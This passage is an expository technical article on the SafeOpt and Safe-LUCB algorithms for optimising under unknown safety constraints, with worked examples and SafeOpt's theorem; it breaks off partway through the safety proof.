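# SafeOpt and Safe-LUCB (Safe LinUCB): Bayesian and linear bandit methods for optimising under unknown safety constraints

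## What does it mean to optimise under an unknown safety constraint?

SafeOpt and Safe-LUCB are algorithms for finding good actions by trying them when some are dangerous and nobody knows in advance exactly which. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, and *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) introduced Safe-LUCB, also called Safe LinUCB. Both address a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among actions where only the noisy result of the chosen action is visible. Possible uses include medical therapy, tuning robot controllers and managing demand on a power grid.

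Electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury is one of the cases that motivated SafeOpt. Surgeons implant an array of electrodes over the lower spinal cord, and the pulses can help a paralysed patient stand. Clinicians choose the active electrodes, their polarities, and the strength, width and frequency of the pulses. *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces* (Sui, Yue and Burdick, 2017) puts the number of possible configurations at about 43 million. Testing one a minute without stopping would take about 82 years. The best configuration varies considerably between patients, and one patient's response to the same configuration varies between trials.

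Bad configurations are often painful and can set back the rehabilitation. A fixed table of permitted values is not much help because tolerance differs between patients, as Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, point out for electrical stimulation of the nervous system generally. Clinicians still search largely by hand, and Wang, Bieshanbieke and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery*, describe the choice of settings in most studies as empirical and iterative. SafeOpt automates the procedure a cautious clinician would follow, starting from a few settings that the patient tolerates and moving on to similar ones.

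### The formal problem

Let D be the set of actions, in this case the stimulation settings. An unknown function f gives each action x an expected reward f(x), such as the strength of a muscle's response. In round t the method picks an action xₜ and observes yₜ = f(xₜ) + nₜ, where nₜ is random noise. The aim is a high reward, subject to the condition

f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t,

where h is a known safety threshold. Since f is unknown, the set of safe actions is unknown too. With a known constraint the difficulty would largely vanish, because one could strike out the unsafe actions before the first experiment. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a tutorial, still locates the main challenge in finding safe decisions at each step while trading off the expansion of the safe set against the search for the best action inside it.

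Round-wise safety means that, with high probability, every action in the whole run satisfies the safety constraint. This is stricter than requiring each action to be safe with high probability. If each of 300 actions were independently safe with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them were safe would be only about 5%.

In the original SafeOpt problem, a single function measures both reward and safety. This works poorly for some applications. For example, a robot controller can follow its target closely and still overshoot or exceed the limits on its motors. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore represents the constraints with separate unknown functions.

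Safe-LUCB uses the opposite sign. It minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, and its constraint is an upper limit. The expected loss of an action x is μᵀx, where μ is an unknown vector, and each action must satisfy μᵀBx ≤ c, with a known matrix B and a known positive limit c. Danger therefore lies below h in SafeOpt and above c in Safe-LUCB. Safe-LUCB also receives no measurement of the constraint itself. It observes the noisy loss, estimates μ from it, and infers from that estimate which actions are safe. (The letter μ has another meaning in the Gaussian-process formulas below, where it denotes a mean.)

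SafeOpt and Safe-LUCB apply the safety constraint to every round, whereas earlier work on constrained bandits studied limits on totals. In problems with a budget, each action uses up some of a resource, and the run ends when the resource is gone. In another group of problems, the cumulative reward must stay above a fraction 1 − α of what a baseline strategy would have earned, so good rounds can make up for bad ones. For example, if α = 0.1 and the baseline earns 1 per round, a method that has collected 100 in its first 100 rounds can then go eleven rounds with zero reward, because 100 still exceeds 0.9 × 111 = 99.9. Under a round-wise constraint, one painful setting breaks the constraint even after a hundred comfortable ones. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) also separates problems that tolerate a limited number of unsafe trials, such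 as crashes of an expensive simulation, from problems that tolerate none, which are the kind SafeOpt and Safe-LUCB are designed for.

### Why a seed set and a regularity assumption are both necessary

A method needs a seed set S₀ of actions known to be safe before learning starts, because otherwise its first trial might be unsafe. A statistical model does not remove this risk by itself. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) notes that the usual prior, with a mean of zero everywhere, contains too little information to identify any action as safe with high probability. For instance, if the safety threshold is also zero, this prior gives every action an even chance of being unsafe.

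Seed sets usually come from experience. In robotics, a simulation or general knowledge of the machine often supplies settings that are safe but perform poorly. Safe-LUCB obtains its seed set from a known bound on the length of μ. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) still assumes a non-empty initial safe set, because every decision has to fall inside the current safe set.

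If f could take any value at any action, trials of one action would give no information about any other, and the method could never leave the seed set S₀. Some regularity assumption therefore has to connect the values at different actions. One such assumption is Lipschitz continuity, under which a constant L limits how fast f can change, so that f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Suppose a tried action has a value of at least 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 and L is 2. Every action within a distance of 0.3 is then safe, because its value can be at most 0.6 lower. Trials of those actions may show that their values are also high, which would allow the method to expand the safe set further. Safe-LUCB assumes linearity instead, so a trial of any action adds information about the one vector μ on which the safety of every action depends.

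The certified safe set contains the actions that the data and assumptions so far show to be safe with high probability. It lies inside the true safe set and is usually smaller. Some safe actions may never enter it. For example, if a wide band of unsafe actions separates two safe regions, a method whose seed set lies in one region cannot certify actions in the other. The reachable set contains every action that a method could eventually certify by starting from the seed set and stepping from one certified action to the next. SafeOpt aims for the best action in the reachable set, because no method under the same restrictions could guarantee finding the best action overall.

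### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

A Lipschitz constant only limits how fast f can change, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process (GP) to estimate f from noisy results. A GP is a probability distribution over functions in which the values of f at any finite set of actions are jointly Gaussian. It gives a mean and an uncertainty for every untried action. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A kernel that falls off slowly with distance describes a smooth function, in which neighbouring actions have similar values.

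With a prior mean of zero and Gaussian noise of variance σ², the posterior after t trials has the mean and variance

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ y

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x).

The vector y contains the t observed results, kₜ(x) contains the covariances between x and each tried action, Kₜ is the matrix of covariances among the tried actions, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed results, with weights that depend on how closely x is related to the tried actions and how closely those actions are related to one another. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x) and falls according to how much the trials reveal about x. It depends on which actions were tried, but not on the observed results.

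The table applies the formulas to a single trial. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and a trial of action P returns the result 1. Action Q is similar to P (covariance 0.8), and action R is hardly related to it (covariance 0.1). The last two columns show the mean minus and plus two standard deviations.

| Action | Covariance with P | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
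|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (tried) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.09 | 1.69 |
| Q (similar) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.76 | 2.04 |
| R (unrelated) | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.91 | 2.07 |

Confidence bounds are lower and upper limits that contain the true value with a stated probability. Their general form is μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x), where √βₜ replaces the factor 2 in the table. A safety guarantee requires the bounds to hold for all actions and rounds at once, so βₜ must be chosen carefully.

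*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) derives suitable values under two alternative assumptions about f. The first is that f is a sample from the GP. The second is that f is any fixed function with a bounded RKHS norm, a measure of how complex a function is relative to the kernel. SafeOpt's guarantee rests on the second assumption and needs a known limit on the norm. The width of the bounds depends on that limit and on the information gain γₜ, the most information that t samples can provide about f. A kernel that permits rougher functions has a larger information gain, because there is more to learn, so it needs wider bounds.

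### Optimism and pessimism

Srinivas and colleagues used these bounds in an algorithm called GP-UCB, for "upper confidence bound", which ignores safety. In each round it picks the action with the highest value of

μₜ₋₁(x) + √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x),

the mean plus a multiple of the uncertainty. This is optimism: the rule chooses the action whose reward could be best within the confidence bounds. Two simpler rules do worse. A rule that always takes the highest mean tends to settle on a shallow local peak; in the table it would repeat P. A rule that always takes the largest uncertainty spends trials on regions where no maximum could lie. Optimism tends to correct itself, because a disappointing result lowers the upper bound of the action and the choice moves elsewhere.

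Safety requires using the same bounds pessimistically, allowing an action only if it is safe for every value within them. In SafeOpt's convention, this means the lower bound must be at least h. If h is −1, P and Q in the table pass, but R fails because its lower bound is −1.91. GP-UCB would pick R, since its upper bound of 2.07 is the highest of the three. Greater uncertainty raises the upper bound and reduces the lower one, so the actions that optimism favours are often the hardest to certify as safe. Safe-LUCB combines pessimism about the constraint with optimism about the loss.

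### Two goals

The measure of success depends on whether the rewards received during the trials matter. In best-action identification they don't, and the goal is to name one near-best action at the end. The measure is simple regret, the gap in expected reward between the best action and the recommended one. If rewards during the trials matter, the measure is cumulative regret, the total reward lost over all rounds compared with always playing the best safe action. SafeOpt pursues best-action identification, and Safe-LUCB tries to keep cumulative regret low.

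*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, each wrong treatment harms a patient, so the losses during the trial count. When a company tests formulas for a skin cream, only the quality of the product it finally sells matters.

A method can do well by one measure and badly by the other. For example, suppose there are ten actions, all safe. One has a reward of 1, another has 0.9, and the other eight have 0.2, and the noise is small enough for ten trials of each action to rank them correctly.

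- Method 1 tries every action ten times and then recommends the best. Its simple regret is 0. Its cumulative regret over the 100 rounds is 10 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.8 = 65.
- Method 2 plays the 0.9 action in all 100 rounds and recommends it. Its simple regret is 0.1, and its cumulative regret is only 10.

Which method has the lower cumulative regret depends on the length of the run. If Method 1 always plays the best action after round 100, its regret stops growing, while Method 2's keeps growing by 0.1 per round. The two totals are equal at round 650. An exploration phase with high regret can therefore reduce the total if enough rounds follow, and Safe-LUCB's design relies on this.

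If the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, the best action tried so far must approach the optimum, since it is at least as good as the average action tried. For GP-UCB, Srinivas and colleagues proved that cumulative regret over T rounds grows at most like √(Tβγ), up to logarithmic factors, with β and γ taken at round T. For common smooth kernels this is slower than T, so the average shrinks. However, a guarantee of convergence to the best action does not limit the regret incurred during the search.

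Very low cumulative regret also limits how fast a method can identify the best action. Bubeck and colleagues proved, for a finite set of actions with success-or-failure rewards, that a smaller guaranteed cumulative regret implies a larger lower bound on the simple regret. This is because a method whose cumulative regret grows as slowly as possible tries each poor action only about log n times in n rounds, whereas the fastest identification needs a number of trials proportional to n. The result applies to long runs. They also found that methods built for low cumulative regret can still give the better recommendation in short and moderate runs.

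### How optimism gets stuck

Applying GP-UCB's rule only to the certified safe set keeps the method safe but can stop it from learning. For example, suppose action A is certified and has a reward of 0.5, while action B is certified and has a reward of at most 0.3. Testing B would certify action C, whose reward is 1. The optimistic rule plays the action with the highest upper bound. A's upper bound is at least 0.5 and B's is 0.3, so the rule always plays A and never tests B.

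Suppose A, B and C lie on a line at positions 0, 0.5 and 1.25, the threshold is −0.5, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The true reward of B is 0.28, but the bounds so far only place it between 0.1 and 0.3. The reward of C could then be as low as 0.1 − 0.75 = −0.65, which is below the threshold, and A is too far away to certify C. A few tests of B could raise its lower bound to 0.26. The worst case for C would then be 0.26 − 0.75 = −0.49, which is above the threshold, so C would be certified. Further trials of A can't certify C if they leave the bounds on B unchanged.

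The method fails at both goals. It recommends A, whose reward is 0.5 below that of the best action, and its cumulative regret after 1,000 rounds is 500. Testing B ten times would have incurred 7.2 in regret and allowed the method to move on to C.

Ordinary GP-UCB escapes this trap because it may try C, whose large uncertainty gives it a high upper bound. Under the safety constraint, C can't be tried until it is certified safe. B is worth testing because the result could help certify C, but an upper bound on B's own reward doesn't account for that benefit. Sui and colleagues (2015) saw the same failure in simulations of a rule they called Safe-UCB, which sometimes passed over low-reward actions just above the safety threshold and stayed at a local optimum. SafeOpt deliberately tests actions that might enlarge the certified safe set, even when their reward is poor, and Safe-LUCB starts with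 random safe trials before it begins choosing actions optimistically.

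## How does SafeOpt choose its next experiment?

SafeOpt makes one trial per round. It first updates a confidence interval for each action and works out which actions are certainly safe. Among these, it identifies the actions that might enlarge the certified safe set and those that might be the best, then tries whichever has the widest interval. The pseudocode in the 2015 paper by Sui and colleagues takes as inputs a finite set of actions D, a GP prior, the Lipschitz constant L, the seed set S₀ and the safety threshold h.

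A small example with seven actions on a line shows each step. SafeOpt does not know the true values in the table.

| Action | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The threshold h is 0, so action 1.5 is the only unsafe one, and action 3 is the best. Neighbouring actions are 0.5 apart and their values differ by at most 0.5, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 is correct. The seed set contains only action 0. The confidence intervals below are invented to keep the arithmetic short, and each trial narrows only the interval of the action tried. In a real GP, a trial would usually narrow the intervals of neighbouring actions too.

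### Confidence intervals that never widen

Let Qₜ(x) be the GP confidence interval from the previous section, μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x). SafeOpt intersects it with all the earlier ones for the same action:

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x).

The lower bound ℓₜ(x) and the upper bound uₜ(x) are the two ends of Cₜ(x), and the width wₜ(x) is the difference between them.

The intersection matters because Qₜ(x) can move between rounds when a noisy result shifts the mean, or widen as βₜ grows with t. Suppose the GP interval of some action is [0.5, 1.1] in round 10 and [0.4, 1.0] in round 11. With L = 1 and h = 0, SafeOpt could certify every action within 0.5 of it using the first interval, but only those within 0.4 using the second. An action 0.45 away would lose its certificate, but the intersection, [0.5, 1.0], preserves it. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and optimality in learning-based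 control at low computational cost* that the step keeps the intervals from growing, so the safe set cannot shrink. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that the convergence proof depends on the intersection.

Intersecting the intervals does not lower the confidence level, because if the GP bounds contain the true value in every round, so does their intersection. However, if one interval misses the true value, the intersection misses it for the rest of the run.

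The starting interval C₀(x) is [h, ∞) for actions in the seed set and the whole real line for all others. This keeps the seeds certified as safe even when there is little data. In the GP table of the previous section, action P had a lower bound of −0.09 after one trial. If P were a seed and h were 0, the GP interval alone would not show P to be safe. Intersecting it with [0, ∞) gives [0, 1.69], so P stays in the safe set.

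The rest of the algorithm uses only these intervals, so another estimator can replace the GP if its bounds are valid. Baumann and colleagues use a weighted average of nearby results, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, because the computation required for standard GP regression grows with the cube of the number of trials. They keep SafeOpt's sets and selection rule almost unchanged.

### The certified safe set

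SafeOpt next updates the certified safe set:

Sₜ = {x′ in D : ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁},

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two actions. This is the Lipschitz argument from the previous section, applied to the lower bound at x. A certified action x therefore certifies everything within a distance of (ℓₜ(x) − h)/L.

In the first round, the interval of action 0 is [0, ∞). Its lower bound equals the threshold, so action 0 certifies only itself, and SafeOpt has no other action to try. The pseudocode in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit by setting the first safe set equal to the seed set. If the trial narrows the interval at 0 to [0.8, 1.2], action 0.5 passes because 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, but action 1 fails because 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The safe set becomes {0, 0.5}.

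SafeOpt classifies 0.5 as safe using only evidence from action 0. Suppose the GP interval at 0.5 is [−0.2, 1.6]. Its lower bound is below the threshold, but the Lipschitz constant guarantees a value of at least 0.3. SafeOpt does not use this guarantee to tighten the interval, which stays at [−0.2, 1.6] until the GP narrows it. Sui and colleagues also describe a more aggressive variant that accepts an action when its own lower bound is at least h, and some later versions use only that test.

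The update uses only actions from the previous round's safe set, so a newly added action cannot help certify others until the next round. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, illustrate the delay with a chain of m actions in which the lower bound of each is high enough to certify the next. A one-step update takes m − 1 rounds to certify the whole chain, while repeating the update within a single round certifies it without additional trials.

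When safety depends on several functions, Berkenkamp and colleagues require an action to pass the test for every function. Each function's proof may come from a different neighbour. For example, one tested controller setting might show that a new setting keeps a robot's speed within its limit, while another shows that it keeps the robot's tilt within its limit.

### Expanders

An expander is a certified action whose further trials might enlarge the safe set. To find the expanders, SafeOpt counts how many new actions each certified action could certify at best:

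gₜ(x) = the number of actions x′ outside Sₜ with uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The set of expanders Gₜ contains every x in Sₜ for which gₜ(x) > 0. This is the safety test with the upper bound in place of the lower one, so x is an expander if it would certify at least one new point as safe were its value as high as the data still allow.

With the interval [0.8, 1.2], action 0 is an expander. Its lower bound is too low to certify action 1 as safe, but its upper bound gives 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so more trials of action 0 might certify it. Action 0.5 is also an expander, because its upper bound gives 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1.

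This optimism adds no risk, because SafeOpt uses it only to choose among actions that have already passed the pessimistic test. It also identifies trials that cannot expand the safe set. As long as the intervals are valid, an action's lower bound can never rise above its present upper bound, so if even the upper bound certifies nothing new, no number of further trials will. How many new actions a trial might certify does not affect the choice, so an action that might certify one ranks equally with an action that might certify a hundred.

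On a line, the safe set grown from one seed is an interval, and its endpoints are the possible expanders (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019, *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*). On a coarse grid like this one, an action inside the interval can also be an expander while its upper bound is still loose.

With more parameters, the search for expanders takes a lot of computation because SafeOpt compares certified actions with uncertified ones. On a grid of 50 × 50 actions, half of them certified, there are about 1.6 million pairs to check. Some versions have no Lipschitz constant and define an expander through the GP. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), for instance, defines it as a safe action that would enlarge the safe set if it were added to the GP's data. Testing this requires a separate GP update for each candidate.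 *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) replaced the exhaustive search with a series of numerical optimisation problems and cut the computation needed to about a seventh.

### Potential maximisers

The second group of candidates consists of the certified actions that could still be the best one in the safe set:

Mₜ = {x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) ≥ the largest lower bound in Sₜ}.

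SafeOpt rules out an action as a potential maximiser when its upper bound is below another action's lower bound, because the other action is then guaranteed to have a higher value. In the example, the largest lower bound is 0.8, at action 0. Both certified actions have upper bounds above 0.8, so both are potential maximisers. An action with the interval [0.2, 0.6] would be ruled out.

Sui and colleagues divide a run into stages during which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage, both groups of candidates can only shrink, because upper bounds fall and lower bounds rise. The groups can grow again when SafeOpt certifies new actions, but only those new actions can join. An action that has dropped out of either group never returns to it, because a larger safe set leaves fewer actions to certify and can only raise the largest lower bound.

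### The widest interval

SafeOpt tries the action with the widest confidence interval among the expanders and potential maximisers:

xₜ = the action in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ with the largest wₜ(x).

The interval is 0.4 wide for action 0 and 1.8 wide for action 0.5, so SafeOpt tries 0.5. It then observes the noisy result, updates the GP and starts the next round.

Expected reward affects this choice only through Mₜ, which excludes actions that cannot be the best. SafeOpt therefore avoids the problem described in the previous section, where the optimistic rule kept playing A and never tested B. In that example, B is an expander because its upper bound minus its distance to C is 0.3 − 0.75 = −0.45, just above the threshold of −0.5. Once A's interval is narrower than 0.2, B has the wider interval, and SafeOpt tries it despite its low reward.

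Berkenkamp and colleagues reject the simpler rule of trying the most uncertain action in the whole safe set, because it wastes trials on learning about actions that affect neither the size of the safe set nor the location of the maximum. They say SafeOpt typically explores almost exclusively at first, because with common kernels the most uncertain actions lie at the edge of the safe set. When results there come closer to the safety limit, SafeOpt begins to alternate between expanding the set and refining its estimate of the maximum.

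If reward and safety are separate functions, each action has a confidence interval for each function, and Berkenkamp and colleagues use the widest. The functions' scales then matter, because an uncertainty of 5 degrees in a robot's tilt cannot be compared directly with one of 0.1 metres in its tracking error. The researchers suggest rescaling the data or dividing each width by the prior variance of its function.

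Recent methods still use the same rule. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps both groups of candidates and chooses the candidate with the widest interval. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that moves between states. In this setting, an expander is a certified state from which some action might lead to an uncertified state that could still prove safe. The agent selects the expander with the widest interval, and if there are no expanders, it reduces the largest uncertainty left in the certified region. It considers reward only in a second phase.

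### Stopping and returning an action

The pseudocode has no stopping condition. Sui and colleagues suggest stopping when the widest interval among the candidates is no wider than a chosen tolerance ε. The tolerance only determines when SafeOpt stops, so it does not affect which actions SafeOpt tries before then.

Baumann and colleagues add a second condition for stopping, that the safe set did not change in the latest round. A newly certified action can certify others only in the next round, so a run that stops right after an expansion might miss a further one.

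The action SafeOpt returns is the one with the highest lower bound in the safe set:

x̂ₜ = the action in Sₜ with the largest ℓₜ(x).

This is a cautious choice. Suppose one action has the interval [0.6, 1.6] and another has [0.9, 1.1]. The first has the higher midpoint, but SafeOpt returns the second because its lower bound is higher. The same formula gives a recommendation after any round, so the experiment can stop early if a patient tires or a machine is needed elsewhere. Under the assumptions of the next section, the value of the action returned at the end is within ε of the best value that SafeOpt could safely reach.

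*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) returns an action by the same rule, but stops after a fixed number of rounds or when no candidates remain. With the 2015 definitions and valid intervals, the candidates cannot run out, because the action with the highest lower bound is always a potential maximiser. Only a tolerance or a round limit can therefore end the run.

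### The rest of the example

The table follows the example from the first round to the last, with ε = 0.16. Each row shows the situation just before SafeOpt chooses an experiment. Several trials take place between the last two rows.

| Step | Intervals of the certified actions | Expanders | Potential maximisers | SafeOpt's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0: [0, ∞) | 0 | 0 | Try 0 |
| 2 | 0: [0.8, 1.2]; 0.5: [−0.2, 1.6] | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | Try 0.5 |
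| 3 | 0: [0.8, 1.2]; 0.5: [0.7, 1.1]; 1: [−0.5, 1.3] | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | Try 1 |
| 4 | 0: [0.8, 1.2]; 0.5: [0.7, 1.1]; 1: [0.2, 0.6] | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5 | Try any of the three |
| 5 | 0: [0.92, 1.08]; 0.5: [0.82, 0.98]; 1: [0.31, 0.49] | None | 0, 0.5 | Stop and return 0 |

At step 3, the trial of action 0.5 has raised that action's lower bound to 0.7. This certifies action 1, because 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Action 0 is no longer an expander, because the nearest uncertified action is now 1.5, and 1.2 − 1.5 is negative. SafeOpt tries action 1 next because it has the widest interval.

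After the disappointing result at step 4, action 1 has an upper bound of 0.6, so it cannot be the best action, and its lower bound of 0.2 is too low to certify a new action. It is still an expander because it might certify action 1.5, since 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Action 0.5 might also certify 1.5, since 1.1 − 1 = 0.1. All three intervals have a width of 0.4, and SafeOpt rotates among them, always choosing the widest.

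Eventually the upper bound of action 1 falls to 0.49. Certifying action 1.5 would take 0.5, so action 1 is no longer a candidate and receives no more trials. The upper bound of action 0.5 falls below the 1.0 it would need to certify action 1.5, so it is no longer an expander either. It remains a potential maximiser because its upper bound, 0.98, is still above the lower bound of action 0, 0.92. Both remaining candidates have intervals of width 0.16, so SafeOpt stops and returns action 0, which has the highest lower bound. With a tolerance of 0.4, it would have stopped at step 4 and returned the same action, but without determining whether action 1.5 could be certified.

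The extra trials of action 1 illustrate a criticism by Turchetta and colleagues that SafeOpt reduces uncertainty all along the edge of the safe set, even where this does not help to find the maximum. Here it keeps trying an action that is certainly worse than action 0, without finding a better one. SafeOpt could not have predicted this at step 4, however, because there might have been much better actions beyond 1.5. The criticism is stronger when the maximum is already known to lie well inside the safe set.

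### Why SafeOpt never reaches action 3

To certify action 1.5 as safe, SafeOpt would need a lower bound of at least 0.5 at action 1, 1.0 at action 0.5 or 1.5 at action 0. The true values at these actions are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0. More trials would not help, because a valid lower bound cannot exceed the true value. SafeOpt correctly avoids action 1.5, which is unsafe, with a true value of −0.1.

SafeOpt also cannot skip action 1.5 and certify a higher one. Certifying action 2 from action 1 would require a lower bound of 1.0, and certifying action 3 would require 2.0. Actions 2, 2.5 and 3 therefore stay outside the certified set, even though they are all safe. SafeOpt returns an action with a value of 1.0, although action 3 has a value of 1.4.

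The same holds for any unsafe action on a line. If the value at x is high enough to certify x′, it is also high enough to certify every action between them, because those actions are closer to x. So if any action between them is unsafe, SafeOpt cannot certify x′ from x. A finer grid would let SafeOpt get closer to the unsafe region but not cross it. With two or more parameters, a path of safe actions might lead around the unsafe region, and SafeOpt could follow it if the values along the path were far enough above the threshold.

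Setting the Lipschitz constant L too high shrinks the reachable part further. If L were 2 in the example, action 0 would need a lower bound of 1.0 to certify action 0.5 as safe. Action 0's true value is exactly 1.0, and a finite number of noisy trials cannot be expected to raise the lower bound that far, so in practice SafeOpt would never leave the seed.

More prior knowledge can solve the problem of action 3, though more trials cannot. Suppose a clinician already knew that action 3 was safe and added it to the seed set. SafeOpt would then explore from both ends of the line. Once the lower bound of action 3 rose above, say, 1.2, it would exceed the upper bound of action 0, and SafeOpt would return action 3.

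## What does SafeOpt guarantee, and why?

Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt tries only safe actions and eventually finds one that is nearly as good as the best action it could safely reach. Which actions it can reach depends on how accurately it learns f, so the theorem requires a more exact definition of the reachable set than the one used so far.

### The reachable set and the ε-reachable maximum

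Suppose a method knows f to within an error of ε at every action in a set S. Sui and colleagues define the one-step reachability operator as the set of actions that the method could then certify:

Rε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

This is SafeOpt's safety test with f(x′) − ε in place of the lower bound. Once the method has learned f at the new actions to the same accuracy, it can apply the operator again. The closure R̄ε(S₀) is the set reached when repeated steps from the seed set add no more actions. Since D is finite, this takes fewer than |D| steps, where |D| is the number of actions. The ε-reachable maximum is the highest value of f in the closure.

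With ε = 0, the closure contains every action that a method could reach if it knew f perfectly on the certified actions. A larger ε can shrink the closure but cannot enlarge it. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe learning to accuracy ε as equivalent to requiring a slack of at least ε in the constraints. In the seven-action example, the closure is {0, 0.5, 1} for any ε up to 0.4, so the ε-reachable maximum is 1.0.

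In other problems, a small change in ε matters a great deal. Suppose the threshold is 0, the Lipschitz constant is 1, and three actions lie on a line:

- A, the seed, is at position 0 and has a value of 0.5.
- B is at position 0.4 and has a value of 0.9.
- C is at position 1.1 and has a value of 1.6.

With ε = 0.10, A certifies B, because 0.5 − 0.10 − 0.4 = 0. B then certifies C, because 0.9 − 0.10 − 0.7 = 0.1. The ε-reachable maximum is 1.6. With ε = 0.11, A can no longer certify B, and the ε-reachable maximum drops to 0.5. The tolerance ε therefore affects both SafeOpt's target, the ε-reachable maximum, and how close SafeOpt must come to it.

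### Why no method can certify more

Sui and colleagues argue that a method that learns f only to accuracy ε can never certify an action outside the closure R̄ε(S₀). For any such action x, they construct a second function g. Inside the closure, g is lower than f by ε, except at seeds that would then fall below the threshold h, where g equals h. Outside the closure, g falls from these values as steeply as the Lipschitz constant L permits. The method cannot tell f and g apart, because they differ by at most ε on the closure, both respect the Lipschitz constant, and the seeds are safe under both.

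However, g(x) is below h. If g(x) were at least h, some action x′ in the closure would satisfy f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h, and x would belong to the closure too. The method cannot rule out that the true function is g, so it cannot certify x as safe.

This argument uses only the Lipschitz assumption. SafeOpt also assumes a bound on the RKHS norm, which can exclude some functions that the Lipschitz constant allows. A method that uses the GP's lower bound at x may therefore certify actions outside the closure. The more aggressive variant of SafeOpt uses this bound, and Sui and colleagues say a similar theorem holds for that variant, with a larger sample bound.

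### The theorem

Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper makes four assumptions about a problem with a finite set of actions:

- f is Lipschitz continuous with the constant L that SafeOpt uses.
- The squared RKHS norm of f is at most B, a number known in advance.
- The noise has a mean of zero given everything that has happened so far, and its size never exceeds a known limit σ.
- The seed set is not empty, and every action in it is safe.

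The confidence intervals must use

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and γₜ is the information gain. Sui and colleagues took this formula from the analysis of GP-UCB by Srinivas and colleagues. A lower permitted probability of failure makes the intervals wider.

Under these assumptions, the following two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

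- **Safety:** f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t ≥ 1.
- **Near-optimality:** in every round t ≥ t*, the action x̂ₜ that SafeOpt would return has a value of at least the ε-reachable maximum minus ε.

The number t* is the smallest positive integer that satisfies

t* / (βγ) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²,

with β and γ taken at round t*. Here |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of actions in the closure for ε = 0, and C₁ = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²).

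The probability is over the noise only. The function f is fixed, and an adversary could even have chosen it, provided it satisfies the assumptions. It need not be a sample from the GP. Srinivas and colleagues point out that such samples generally have an infinite RKHS norm, because they are rougher than the functions in the RKHS. On a finite set of actions, common kernels give every function a finite norm, but the user still needs a valid bound B on that norm.

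The original theorem also has a mismatch in its treatment of noise. SafeOpt computes its intervals as if the noise were Gaussian, but Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it violates the theorem's own assumption. Berkenkamp and colleagues removed this problem by using a later confidence bound,

√βₜ = B + 4σ √(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ)),

where B now limits the norm itself instead of its square. This version, written here for a single function, covers sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian.

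*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* also needs no separate Lipschitz constant. A function with RKHS norm ‖f‖ can differ between x and x′ by at most ‖f‖ √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))), so a bound on the norm limits how fast f can change when distance is measured with the kernel. The sample bound for this method has almost the same form as the one above.

### Why every trial is safe

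With the stated choice of β, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that all the confidence intervals, for every action and every round, contain the true values. Whenever they do, the rest of the proof is deterministic and both guarantees follow, so the guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

Safety takes one line. SafeOpt certifies x only if some previously certified action x′ satisfies ℓₜ(x′) − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h. Then

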